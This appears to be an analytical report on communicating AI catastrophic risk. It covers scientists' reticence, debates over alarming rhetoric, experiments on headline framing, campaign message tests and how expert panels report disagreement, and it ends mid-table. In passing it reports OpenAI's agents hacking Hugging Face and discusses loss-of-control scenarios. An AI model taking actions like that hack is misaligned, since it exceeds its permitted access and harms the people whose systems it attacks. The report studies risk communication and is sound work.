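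Interviews suggest that some scientists understated their concerns. Jonathan Shanklin, one of the discoverers of the Antarctic ozone hole, said that for many future climate scenarios, scientists' best guesses had been worse than those the IPCC published. He put this down to the fear of crying wolf. Scientists had a recent example of the risk. In February 1992, NASA warned that an ozone hole might open over the Arctic that spring. The late winter was warmer than expected, no hole appeared, and conservative newspapers accused the agency of spreading panic. A NASA spokesman said it would not issue another press release until it had "a complete story to tell". A severe Arctic ozone hole formed in 2011.

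Fear of critics probably doesn't fully explain scientists' caution. Brysse and colleagues found similar caution in the debate over whether a meteorite wiped out the dinosaurs, in which no industry or political party had a stake. Many geologists resisted the idea partly because it was so dramatic. This reticence is not sycophancy, since such scientists are not trying to please anyone, but it distorts the public's picture of the risk just as much.

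Nobody can compare forecasts of an AI catastrophe with outcomes, as has been done for climate change, so any case for the same bias in AI research has to rest on analogy. The analogy seems strongest for official reports. In 2007, the IPCC projected that sea level would rise by 0.18 to 0.59 metres by 2100. It left out possible rapid changes in polar ice flow because it had no reliable way to model them. Soon afterwards, individual scientists published estimates of up to two metres. A report on AI that counted only well-measured harms would leave out loss of control for the same reason. Brysse and colleagues suspect that the bias is stronger in groups, because assessments are designed to reach agreement.

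The analogy with geologists is weaker for individual AI researchers. Computer science has no equivalent of the preference for gradual explanations that geologists had held for more than a century. Many people who discuss extinction through AI also work for companies or campaign groups and publish essays and social media posts, where drama gets attention. If the field attracts people who already expect AI to transform the world, as Narayanan and Kapoor suspect, they may also accept dramatic claims on less evidence. Specialists may well understate the danger in joint reports and overstate it on social media, so a non-specialist who assumes they always err in the same direction would misjudge one or the other.

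### The dispute over tone

Coxon's posts drew more than 125 million views, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all' gave up*. He seems to have had little financial reason to exaggerate, since he left Anthropic after four months, two months before he would have received any of its shares. He also said that he had not seen the company compromise safety to beat its competitors. This makes it more likely that he meant what he wrote, but it is weak evidence that he was right, because people also give up money for mistaken beliefs.

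On 21 September, a reporter asked members of the UN's new scientific panel on AI about statements like his, and The Straits Times published their answers in *UN AI experts warn against ‘apocalyptic’ rhetoric on risks* (2026). Joelle Barral, who is also an executive at Google DeepMind, said that "investing in fear is not that helpful" and that scientists should work out what they know and what they don't. Maria Ressa, a journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner, complained that people had long talked about AI as if either killer robots were coming or nothing mattered. Yoshua Bengio, the panel's co-chair, said that "someone else can also shout very loudly", but he also wanted a rational global discussion of both the severity of the risks and the uncertainty.

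The headline presents the three as on the same side, but Bengio objected to shouting, not to saying that the danger may be severe. Barral's remark is more ambiguous. Fear can be unhelpful and still be justified, and a scientist who believes that AI could kill everyone does not become better calibrated by keeping quiet. Barral, as an executive of a company that develops AI, also has an interest in a calmer public, just as Amodei has an interest in regulation that suits Anthropic, but neither interest proves the speaker wrong.

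Soares gives an example of how softening can turn into pandering. At a dinner with an elected official, he encouraged other guests to say what they really thought about AI. The boldest claim they made was that future AI might help Iranians work out how to make nuclear material. The official replied that a much bigger worry was superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) wiping out humanity, perhaps starting within three years. If the guests shared that fear, they had hidden it to suit a view the official did not hold. Speakers who soften their beliefs to look sensible are telling the audience what they think it wants to hear, which they may misjudge.

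One dinner can't show how politicians in general would react, and the official's identity is secret. Soares's other evidence is the praise for his book. He and his co-author approached about seven national security professionals, of whom five praised it strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. But most people who work in AI declined to comment, as did most elected officials, and he acknowledges that the evidence is partly filtered. The endorsements show that blunt language can win approval, but not that readers gained a more accurate idea of the risk. If blunt language is popular, using it may also be a way to please the audience.

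In January, Amodei advised people who discuss AI risk to avoid "doomerism", by which he meant thinking about the subject in a quasi-religious way, and criticised language reminiscent of religion or science fiction. The blogger Zvi, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, objected that Amodei was positioning himself as the sensible middle and lowering the status of anyone who spoke more plainly. By September, Amodei was describing AI agents as a "fanatically devoted collective". He could fairly reply that the July attack had changed the evidence. But his audience had also become more receptive, because Coxon's resignation had made safety a mainstream concern, as the blogger Alberto noted in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Both the evidence and the likely reward favoured stronger language, so the essay alone can't show which mattered more to him.

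The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because a speaker can state a frightening belief calmly. Soares says in a footnote that by cowardice he means hiding one's beliefs, and he accepts that an arrogant or overconfident manner can cause a backlash. The harder disagreement is about beliefs that go beyond the shared evidence. Bengio wants scientists to distinguish what they know from what they can only "plausibly extrapolate", whereas Soares mainly wants people to say what they think. A speaker can do both by giving an estimate and explaining what it is based on.

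Hubinger's reply to Coxon was more precise than Coxon's best-known sentence, since "could kill us all" is compatible with a probability of 1% or of 90%. Hubinger put the chance of AI killing everyone within the next decade at over 10%, and said that current models were not such a threat. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) also reported his admission that Anthropic had no plan yet for making a superintelligence safe. His figure is more than three times the median that AI specialists gave in the 2022 tournament, and it covers a much shorter period. A listener who heard only Hubinger would know fairly precisely what he believed, but not that many other specialists had thought the danger much smaller.

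## Which messages change what people believe about AI risk?

People who have just read headlines about AI wiping out humanity are somewhat more inclined to believe that it could, according to randomised experiments, which can isolate a message's effect in a way polls cannot. The shifts were mostly small, and in the largest experiment with a follow-up they had disappeared within about two months. None of the researchers measured whether people judged AI risk more accurately afterwards.

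### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

A 2023 editorial in the journal *Nature* urged people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI already poses risks. *Big bang, low bar*, which disputes the editorial, quotes its conclusion that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". Critics of such narratives fear that talk of speculative disasters draws attention away from biased algorithms, deepfake pornography and other harms that AI already causes. Some add that the distraction benefits technology companies.

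Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this claim in three online experiments with 10,800 participants in total. They registered their hypotheses in advance and surveyed 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Participants saw five headlines with short lead texts about existential risks, immediate risks or benefits, except for a control group, which saw none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the texts would differ in content but not in tone.

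The extinction headlines raised participants' ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. The average would rise by 0.25 if one reader in four moved up one step and nobody else moved. On a ten-point scale in the third experiment, the rise was 0.31 points, which was not statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing several hypotheses. The question was also ambiguous. Participants rated how likely AI was to "cause or be capable of causing" the harm, and someone can think AI capable of ending humanity without expecting it to.

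Most of the results count against the distraction claim. In the first experiment, the extinction headlines led readers to rate AI as slightly more capable of causing immediate harms, by 0.18 points out of five. The second experiment gave the critics some support, because readers of those headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, just short of statistical significance after correction. In the third experiment the same rating was 0.11 points higher, well within the range of chance. The published figures imply that a true fall of more than about 0.2 points would be hard to reconcile with that result. It is unclear why the second experiment differed. Half of its participants were British, and all of its participants rated only one statement each about immediate harms, whereas those in the third experiment rated every statement.

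Reading about extinction therefore doesn't seem to make people dismiss present harms, which participants in the third experiment considered more likely than existential ones whatever they had read. But survey participants can rate both dangers highly without choosing between them, whereas an editor who gives a page to extinction has one page fewer for biased hiring software, and a legislature has limited time in each session. Hoes and Gilardi trace the distraction argument partly to an older worry that misguided fears about AI would divert resources, and readers' ratings can't show whether this happens. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes drew a suitably narrow conclusion, that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" make people less alert to present problems.

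### Human-like wording and alarming content

Critics also object to AI coverage that uses human-like verbs. Saying that nobody understands how AI models "think and make the decisions they do" may lead readers to imagine something more capable or more frightening than saying that nobody understands "the mechanisms behind them". Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested both kinds of wording in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* The US National Science Foundation and a South Korean government programme funded the work. Between January and May 2026, the researchers asked Americans without a computer science background for their views on AI before and after they read seven or eight pages. They kept the 815 participants who passed a reading quiz. Of these, 718 read neutral explanations of either chatbot technology or recommendation systems such as Netflix's, about half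 of them in human-like wording and the rest without it.

Hou and colleagues found no detectable difference between the two wordings on 13 measures, including fear of losing control over AI and views of its overall effect on society. The data favoured the hypothesis of no effect on 12 measures and were inconclusive on the other. A small effect could still build up over years of reading.

The remaining 97 participants read excerpts from three published texts on severe danger, one of them about the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton leaving Google to warn about the technology. Hou and colleagues included this group to check that a single reading session could change anyone's views, and it did. These readers came to see AI's effect on society as worse and became less confident that testing can make AI safe. A Bayes factor is how many times more probable the data are if views changed than if they did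 not. It was about 147,000 for the effect on society and 37 for safety testing.

A huge Bayes factor is strong evidence that beliefs changed, but the change itself need not be large. By a standard approximation, which Hou and colleagues don't use, these two Bayes factors correspond to average shifts of very roughly 0.6 and 0.4 standard deviations of participants' individual changes. Although the texts warned that AI could escape human control, the result for beliefs about losing control was inconclusive, perhaps because participants answered different questions on the subject before and after reading. Hou and colleagues compared the 97 participants' answers only with their own earlier ones, so part of the change may come from answering a second survey about AI.

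In Germany, wording did affect how much people trusted AI. In *Effects of Framing and Identity Cues in Science Communication*, Silva Luna, Bilandzic and Bürger (2026) gave 862 people a news article about a chatbot that had answered patients' questions better than doctors did. Some versions stressed progress and others stressed harm and uncertainty. Readers trusted AI more after the progress versions, and still more when the article described the chatbot in machine-like terms such as precision. In a second experiment, 868 people read an article about AI and labour shortages and then used a chatbot. The progress version increased trust only indirectly, by making readers less afraid. Silva Luna and colleagues call the effects modest, and many participants may have answered carelessly. The researchers had planned to exclude anyone who gave the same answer throughout more than one block of questions,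 but they relaxed this rule before analysing the data because it would have removed about three-quarters of participants.

American experiments on framing have had similar results. Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen reported in *Science Communication* in 2025 that framing affects support for developing AI, and Hou and colleagues cite this work as a reason to expect risk-focused texts to change views. In *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, an older experiment, people who read about AI as "social progress" supported it more than people who read about it as "Pandora's box". Pictures, including those of menacing AIs from films, made no difference.

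In a framing experiment by Silva Luna and colleagues, all the readers learned about the same medical study, but those who saw it framed as progress trusted AI more than those who saw it framed as a risk. At least one group must have given the study too much or too little weight, which is a difficulty for anyone who hopes to inform the public.

### What people do, and what they believe two months later

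Researchers can learn more about a message by watching what people do after reading it and asking them again later. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, did both in a survey of 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. They wanted to explain why AI had not become a divisive political issue. The Italian province of Bolzano supported the work, and the ROCKWOOL Foundation Berlin paid Battiston's salary.

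In October and early November 2024, participants read either no statement or one of three statements about automation and AI by an invented politician. The optimistic politician predicted higher productivity and new jobs, the pessimistic one predicted fewer jobs and worse conditions, and the balanced one mentioned both possibilities. Each then promised policies to match. The experiment is therefore a better test of political rhetoric than of factual information. The table shows each statement's effect in percentage points, compared with reading no statement.

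| Statement | Wanted politicians to intervene | Gave job losses as an argument | Willing to sign a petition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −2.9 | −3.0 |
| Balanced | +4.0 | +5.5 | −3.5 |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | +12.1 | No significant change |

The pessimistic statement changed what people wanted from politicians but made them no more willing to sign a petition. Almost 43% of all participants said they intended to sign one of three petitions on Change.org, and about 3% did. The gap is partly due to the survey company, which allowed the link to the petitions only at the end of the questionnaire, but stated intentions are clearly still not a reliable measure of how many people will act.

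The statements mainly changed the views of people who had disagreed with them. The optimistic statement reduced support for intervention only among pessimists, and the other two raised concern about job losses mostly among optimists. So a speaker who tells an audience what it already thinks may be well received but change few minds.

Around two months later, Battiston and colleagues questioned 2,991 of the participants again and found no difference between the groups in what they wanted politicians to do. If the four groups were still similar in size, the survey would probably have detected a lasting effect of 6.7 points, but it could have missed one of two or three points. In the meantime, Donald Trump had won the US election and the German government had collapsed, which may have outweighed the effect of reading one paragraph attributed to a fictional politician. Battiston and colleagues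 also cite earlier work suggesting that the effects of messages that only remind people of an issue fade sooner than the effects of new information. Neither Hoes and Gilardi nor Hou and colleagues report a later survey of their participants, so we don't know how long the effect of reading about extinction lasts.

Some of the immediate effects may be demand effects, in which participants give the answers they think the researchers want. Someone who reads three alarming articles and is then asked, for the second time in an hour, whether AI is bad for society can easily guess the expected answer. Hou and colleagues' group of 97 is the most exposed to this problem. Battiston and colleagues' participants had to answer questions about their statement correctly before continuing, which may have helped them guess what the study was about.

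Demand effects probably don't explain everything. Participants who wanted to please Battiston and colleagues could have chosen the petition that matched the statement they had read, but people who read the optimistic statement were no more willing than others to sign the optimistic petition.

### Why a changed belief may be no more accurate

A message that makes people more worried can improve their judgement or damage it, depending on how worried they should have been. Imagine a set of questions about whether particular AI failures will happen within a year. An audience gives each of them a 20% chance, hears a warning and goes up to 30%. If 40% of the failures then happen, the audience's expected Brier score improves from 0.28 to 0.25 (lower is better). If only 10% happen, the score gets worse, from 0.10 to 0.13. In general, when a message moves an estimate from a to b and the true frequency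 is p, the expected score is

before the message: (a − p)² + p(1 − p)

after the message: (b − p)² + p(1 − p)

so the message helps only if p is closer to b than to a. In the example, more than 25% of the failures would have to happen. An experiment that measures only the distance from a to b shows how persuasive a message is. It leaves out p, and without p we can't tell whether the audience is now better informed.

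None of the experiments described so far shows whether a message made people's beliefs more accurate. Hou and colleagues' readers lost confidence in safety testing, but specialists dispute how well such testing works, so we can't tell whether the readers had too much confidence before or too little afterwards. Hoes and Gilardi asked people to rate from one to ten how likely various outcomes were within ten years, but these ratings aren't probabilities, so nobody can score them for accuracy.

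Several of the researchers came close to measuring accuracy. Hoes and Gilardi asked whether participants believed certain falsehoods, but only ones unrelated to AI. Hou and colleagues tested whether people had understood the articles, and used the results to decide whose answers to keep. Battiston and colleagues offered money for correct answers to factual questions. Only about 12% of the control group came close to the number of industrial robots per 1,000 workers in their country, and most guessed too high. Asked how chatbots such as ChatGPT work, 24% picked the right answer from three options, fewer than the third expected from random guessing. But participants answered these questions only before they read the statements, so the study could not show whether any of the three politicians had left them better informed.

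Any of these teams could easily have tested accuracy as well, for example by asking participants to guess the range of specialists' estimates. If a message raised concern and also brought those guesses closer to the survey results, that would be much stronger evidence that it had informed people than a rise in concern alone.

### What campaigners test, and why

Campaigners want to know which messages get people to act, and they usually decide beforehand what the action should be. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) looked for messages that would create public demand for AI regulation, in the hope that the resulting laws would also reduce catastrophic risks. They work for the Seismic Foundation, the agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, and they name no outside funder in their acknowledgements.

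On 20 and 21 October 2025, 1,063 Americans compared 18 short messages about AI risk, three on each of six themes. In each of 15 rounds, participants saw four messages and chose the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs ranked highest, and messages about children also did well. Weapons of mass destruction ranked in the middle. Inequality and mental health did poorly, and existential risk ranked last, although people aged 18 to 24 placed it fourth.

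This method only ranks messages against one another. Someone who would write to Congress after reading any of the 18 messages could give the same answers as someone whom none would move, and there was no comparison group that read nothing. The survey didn't record any action, and Battiston and colleagues' petitions show that people's intentions to sign can differ greatly from whether they do. People in focus groups cared deeply about jobs but tended to see retraining as their own responsibility, so it is doubtful that the winning theme would bring them into politics. Each theme had three messages, so one poor message could greatly lower its average. Mental health scored badly largely because of a single line about an AI therapist. Without that line, the theme's score was about zero, meaning that people picked the other two messages as best and worst about equally often.

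Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that the extinction message did poorly because people avoid reminders of their own death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle to engage with dangers unlike anything they have experienced. They acknowledge that nobody has tested these mechanisms directly for AI, but their claim that much of the population may be "constitutionally incapable" of engaging with the message goes too far. Hoes and Gilardi's participants moved in the direction of the extinction headlines, and in September 2026 nearly three-quarters of Americans told Quinnipiac that they were concerned about AI threatening human survival. People can evidently engage with the idea, though it may not persuade them to sign anything. The Trippenbach survey took place before the attacks and resignations of 2026, so its ranking may be out of date.

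The research firm Engagious found in the summer of 2026 that a real incident could make catastrophic risk more believable. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of tests, in July and August, in which people turned a dial as they listened to show their moment-to-moment reactions. Conservative and liberal men and women were tested in separate groups. The aim was to develop a persuasive case for safety rules, and the summary names no client. The first script argued that people should worry because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had issued warnings, which liberals found fairly convincing and conservatives did not. The second script replaced the executives with the story of how OpenAI's agents had hacked the company Hugging Face in July. Most participants had not heard of the hack, many were horrified, and Engagious reports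 a "sizable persuasive effect".

The size of the difference can't be determined because the summary gives no scores or number of participants. The two rounds were also not a randomised comparison, and Engagious changed other parts of the script at the same time, including adding an admission that the subject sounds like science fiction. Still, this is the closest any of the message tests comes to informing people. The attack happened and is relevant evidence about whether AI systems can escape control, so a listener who had thought this impossible should change her mind. The dial can't show how far this should move her towards expecting a catastrophe.

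The FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) looked for messages that would lead public discussion away from inevitable harms and towards the ways AI could be designed to reduce bias and serve the public. The researchers set these goals before looking for wording that might achieve them. Between December 2022 and August 2024, they tested messages on 8,255 people across the United States through interviews, group discussions and survey experiments. A message that made people more afraid of AI might therefore count as a failure for FrameWorks and a success for Trippenbach and colleagues, whether or not the fear was justified.

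### When does a winning message become sycophancy?

Choosing the message an audience likes best can amount to sycophancy, and the campaign documents contain clear examples. In its first round, Engagious tried the argument that AI is making people dumber. People who used AI did not think this was true of them, and the argument did badly, so Engagious replaced it with the claim that AI is "dehumanizing", which scored much better. Yet the *International AI Safety Report* lists weaker independent thinking among the risks of widespread AI use, whereas it is hard to say what evidence would show that AI is dehumanising.

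Trippenbach and colleagues also openly use people's known tendency to overestimate how common an event is when they can easily recall an example. The paper says that widely reported suicides of young people who had confided in chatbots lead the public to believe such deaths are more common than they may be. It recommends vivid stories of present harm "regardless of how common they may be". Each story may be true, but a campaign that relies on the audience overestimating how often such things happen is exaggerating. The paper also divides the public into 20 segments and recommends targeting the two that are easiest to mobilise, which makes sense for a campaign but leaves out many of the people who most need to hear about the risks.

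The campaigners can reasonably reply that people do worry about their jobs and their children, and that it is disrespectful to ignore this and lecture them on superintelligence. A speaker can start with those worries, as a doctor starts with the symptom that brought the patient in. Trippenbach and colleagues also argue that the remedies overlap, since safety tests before release, independent audits and legal liability would help against both a harmful chatbot and a far more dangerous system. Participants in Engagious' first round supported the six policies it proposed whether or not they worried about catastrophe. Present harms are also better documented than extinction, so a speaker who didn't care about pleasing the audience might well begin with them too.

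This reply justifies choosing where to begin, but not overstating or understating a risk to suit the listener, or leaving out the speaker's main reason for speaking. The Engagious script does fairly well by that standard, because conservatives and liberals both hear about jobs and children first and about catastrophic risks a few minutes later, and can reject the second part if it doesn't convince them. Trippenbach and colleagues would rely more on lawmakers and campaigners to turn anger about present harms into rules against catastrophic ones. Someone who signed a petition to protect children might never learn that its organisers were also trying to prevent human extinction, or how likely they thought it was.

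## How do expert panels turn disagreement into a public statement?

An expert panel is a group of specialists who assess evidence together and publish a joint account, estimate or statement. Few people have time to compare the opinions of hundreds of AI researchers, so panels do it for them. When the specialists disagree, someone has to choose how to report this, and that choice can shape the public's impression as much as the specialists' beliefs do.

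Suppose ten specialists estimate the chance that AI will cause a catastrophe within five years. Six say 2%, two say 10% and two say 50%, so the mean is about 13% and the median is 2%. If they write a review, they may report that experts disagree. If all ten have to approve every sentence, they may agree only that the risk deserves study. But all ten might sign an appeal to governments to take the risk seriously, and the public would see ten signatures and no disagreement. None of these statements would be false, but each would give readers a different idea of what the ten specialists think.

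### Reviews that scientists control

A team of over 30 people, led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, wrote the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Outside specialists commented on early drafts. Advisers nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations commented on a later draft, as did a group of senior researchers, civil society organisations and companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The writers decided which comments to use, so no government or company could veto a sentence.

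Bengio and colleagues write that "expert opinion on the likelihood of loss of control varies greatly". Some experts find the scenarios implausible, while others think them likely enough to deserve attention because the outcome could be as bad as human extinction. Bengio and colleagues trace the dispute to disagreements about what future AI systems will be able to do, whether they will tend to use those abilities against people's wishes, and where people will deploy them. This description tells readers why specialists disagree, which is harder to find out than a list of their estimates. It doesn't tell them how many specialists hold each view, since "some experts" could mean 5% of the field or 95%.

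The executive summary's paragraph on loss of control defines the term and describes how far current AI systems have come. A minister who read only the summary would not learn that some specialists fear extinction, or that others think the whole idea far-fetched. The summary does mention that economists disagree about AI's effect on jobs, so lack of space can't fully explain the omission.

The UN General Assembly created a second review body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in 2025. The Secretary-General recommended its 40 members and the Assembly appointed them. They serve in a personal capacity, write the reports themselves and have a mandate to document consensus and disagreement. In the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), published in July, they describe the text as a "broad consensus" and add that "no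 member is expected to endorse every single point". One member therefore can't block a finding, but readers can't learn from this statement who disagreed or about what.

The UN panel's wording on loss of control is firmer. The panel writes that as people give AI systems more agency, "the risk of losing control of one or more AI agents grows significantly", and that current oversight can't adequately manage this risk. The passage doesn't mention specialists who find the danger implausible. The panel does describe the disagreement about the economy in detail, with forecasts that range from a productivity gain of under 1% in ten years to a tenfold rise in output under full automation.

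The two reviews' statements on loss of control disagree less than they seem to. Bengio and colleagues reserve the term for cases in which regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The UN panel's phrase, losing control of "one or more AI agents", could also describe an agent that deletes a company's files before someone switches it off. A specialist could accept the panel's sentence and still consider the extreme scenario implausible, but a reader who saw only "loss of control" in both documents would probably miss the difference.

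The public received an even stronger message. In the United Nations (2026) press release, Bengio, who also co-chairs the UN panel, said that science can't currently guarantee that AI will not cause catastrophic harm. His co-chair, Maria Ressa, said that the risks "to societies, to security, and to our species" were too high. Both were speaking for themselves, and the report's disclaimer about broad consensus doesn't cover their remarks. Bengio's statement is also weaker than it sounds, because it could be true whether the chance of catastrophe was one in a thousand or one in two.

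The UN's web page for the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* reduces the message further, to one "central warning" that safeguards can't keep pace with AI's capabilities. The members began their own summary by promising a balanced analysis and calling AI's potential benefits enormous. They also listed questions on which they could not yet draw confident conclusions, including how much AI helps non-state groups make biological weapons.

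### When governments approve every line

The IPCC gives governments much more control over its reports on climate science. Governments help choose the questions, nominate scientists to write the full assessment, and comment on the drafts. Their delegates then go through the summary for policymakers line by line and must agree on the wording, while the scientists make sure it still fits the evidence. A determined delegation can hold up a sentence for hours or have it softened.

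Governments can't easily dispute a summary they have approved. The main drawback is the time this takes. An IPCC assessment cycle takes six to seven years, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, and approval has become harder as climate change has become more politicised. The process may also make summaries less candid, because authors who expect a fight over a strong sentence have a reason to write a milder one. That would add to the scientific reticence that Brysse and colleagues describe.

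Governments argued over how much of this model to copy for AI. Tony Oweke, who wrote the Council on Foreign Relations article, represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI. He recalls that the bloc wanted a loose link through which governments could offer the UN panel guidance, and a larger role for governments in nominating its experts. Richer countries opposed any channel for government influence and largely got their way, though the resolution that set up the panel left its working rules vague.

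Line-by-line approval on the IPCC's timetable would probably be useless for AI. The UN panel cites a study that found the length of certain software tasks leading AI systems can complete has doubled every four to seven months. If that continued, the tasks would become three to eight times longer within a year and more than a thousand times longer within six years. Even yearly reviews go out of date quickly. For example, the hack of Hugging Face came about seven months after the International AI Safety Report's cut-off for evidence.

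The UN panel publishes a report every year and short thematic briefs in between, such as the one it issued in September 2026. The briefs get less scientific scrutiny than the annual reports, so they come out faster but are somewhat less reliable. The panel also lacks the IPCC's main advantage, which is that governments agree to the wording and so can't ignore it without contradicting themselves.

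### Asking 272 specialists three times

In the Delphi method, specialists answer repeated anonymous surveys, seeing the group's answers between rounds so that they can revise their own. Anonymity makes it harder for a famous professor to sway the others and easier for anyone to change their mind. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) used this method to compare 24 risks, ranging from loss of privacy to AI-enabled weapons. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the study and reviewed its design, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) published a summary.

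The 272 participants came from 37 countries and had at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial publications on AI risk or governance. They gave their first ratings in September 2025 and could explain them in writing. In October they saw charts of the group's answers along with unsigned comments, and could revise their own ratings. They did the same in November. The later questionnaires were pre-filled with each person's earlier answers, which saved time but made it easy to leave them unchanged. In all, 214 people completed the three rounds.

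For each risk, participants divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm: negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic. Someone who put 10 points on "catastrophic" was estimating a 10% chance of catastrophic harm within five years. Participants did this once assuming that companies and governments would add no new safeguards, and again assuming that they would make practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risk. They rated only risks on which they claimed expertise, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters. Saeri and colleagues then averaged the answers.

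Without new safeguards, the average chance of catastrophe was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. It was highest for AI systems with dangerous capabilities, at 21.5%, and for weapons and cyberattacks, at 21.0%. With practical safeguards, both fell to about 12%. Misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals that conflict with human ones, is the category closest to loss of control. Its average fell by about eight percentage points, to 9%. Five risks stayed above 10%, and all 24 stayed above 5%.

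A risk counted as "catastrophic" if it caused more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or civilisation-wide harm to something intangible, such as a global collapse of democracy. The scale covered ten areas of harm in all. Someone who gave inequality a 12% chance of catastrophe may therefore have been thinking of money or political power, without expecting anyone to die.

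These thresholds are far from equal. A loss of $100 billion is roughly a thousandth of what the world economy produces in a year. US regulators have typically valued preventing one death at more than $10 million, and at that rate a million deaths would be at least 100 times worse than a $100 billion loss. Saeri and colleagues concede that the levels may not match across different kinds of harm. They first set the financial threshold at $10 billion, but raised it because estimates suggested that some of the risks already did more damage than that every year. The change left a gap in the scale, so a loss of $50 billion fell between "severe" and "catastrophic".

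Saeri and colleagues also acknowledge that their participants were specialists in AI risk, not people with a record of accurate forecasts, and that their probabilities may be less well calibrated than those of skilled forecasters. They preferred specialists because comparing 24 technical risks takes knowledge that most forecasters lack. People who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may also worry about it more than other experts do. The team approached 826 people directly or through colleagues' recommendations, and 163 of them took part. The other participants presumably came through professional networks or a public form on which people could nominate themselves. Participants rated only their own subjects, so a specialist in bioweapons would help to set the figure for weapons, but a sceptic from another field would not.

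### What a headline leaves out

The public summary of the finding about 18 of the 24 risks left out important details from the study. In a footnote, Saeri and colleagues explain that the percentages are averages of personal beliefs, not "calibrated real-world frequencies". They call 10% a convenient reference level and warn that small changes to the scale could move individual risks across it. Chance could also move a risk across that level. False information, one of the 18, averaged 12.8%, with a 95% confidence interval (8.9% to 18.1%) that includes 10%.

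In the abstract, the finding becomes a statement that experts judged 18 risks to have a more than 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes, which no longer mentions that the figure is an average. According to Saeri and colleagues, participants disagreed most about the probability of catastrophe. A few high answers can raise a mean, as they did for the ten imaginary specialists, so most raters of a particular risk may have given it less than 10%.

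MIT's summary for the public, *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, opens its list of findings with the headline "18 of 24 AI risk domains carry ≥10% probability of catastrophic outcomes". The headline omits the experts, so their average belief looks like a property of the risks themselves. The sentence below it adds "experts judged", and the definition of a catastrophe comes further down. But someone who sees only the headline will probably imagine mass death, and can't tell that a large financial loss would also count.

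The headline also invites readers to add the risks together. If 18 independent risks each had exactly a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be

1 − 0.9¹⁸ ≈ 85%.

If instead the same event would set off all 18, the chance would remain 10%. Saeri and colleagues warn in another footnote that they did not ask about this combined probability and that the catastrophes are probably correlated. A war fought with AI-designed weapons, for example, might count under weapons, dangerous capabilities and competition between states. Nothing in the study supports the conclusion that a catastrophe by 2030 is almost certain, though a reader could easily draw it from the headline.

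The public summary goes beyond the study in one respect. MIT writes that "experts point to three implications", including binding rules for AI developers and international coordination. Survey participants were asked who was responsible for addressing each risk, and mostly named developers and governments, but they were not asked which measures anyone should adopt. The implications may well be sensible, but they are the research team's own reading of the results, and a reader would think that 272 specialists had recommended them.

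### One sentence and a list of names

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit organisation, published a one-sentence statement saying that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside other large risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of people signed it, including Bengio, Hinton and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The organisers wrote the sentence and invited people to sign. Invitees could decline but not veto it, and the public could not tell whether someone who hadn't signed disagreed, was busy or had never been invited.

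People with very different beliefs could sign the sentence because it was short and gave no probability, date or cause. Someone who put the chance of extinction at 1% could sign it, and so could someone who put it at 50%. The names were evidence that it wasn't only eccentrics who worried about AI, but they didn't show how large the risk was or why the signatories believed in it.

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, found that 59% of Americans agreed with the statement and 26% disagreed. It then asked a new sample to explain their answers, and 31% of this sample disagreed. Of those who disagreed, 36% said other problems mattered more, 23% said AI would not cause extinction, and 22% said it was not a threat yet. About 9% thought people would keep AI under control. Only 3% dismissed the idea as science fiction.

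The most common objection was to ranking AI alongside nuclear war and pandemics. Many people replied that those were more serious, and others named climate change, which the statement had left out. Someone who believes that AI could cause extinction might still reject that ranking. Only about 7% of the whole sample flatly denied that AI would cause extinction. Respondents' stated reasons may not be their real ones, as the researchers acknowledge, but it would clearly be a mistake to count everyone who disagreed as a sceptic about extinction.

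Many people who answered "not yet" seemed to think that if today's AI can't cause extinction, nobody needs to worry about it today. Bengio and colleagues made a similar judgement about loss of control, but explained which capabilities were missing and how quickly some were improving. The 2023 statement was a single sentence with no room for an explanation, so it gave readers who held this objection no reason to give it up.

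The table compares how the five bodies work.

| Body | Who chooses the members | Who drafts | Who can block a sentence | How dissent appears | What most people see |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report | Governments and international bodies nominate advisers | Over 30 writers, led by the chair | The chair and writers | "Some experts" and "others", without numbers | An executive summary |
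| UN panel | The Secretary-General recommends and the General Assembly appoints | The 40 members | No single member | A note that members need not endorse every point | A press release and the co-chairs' remarks |
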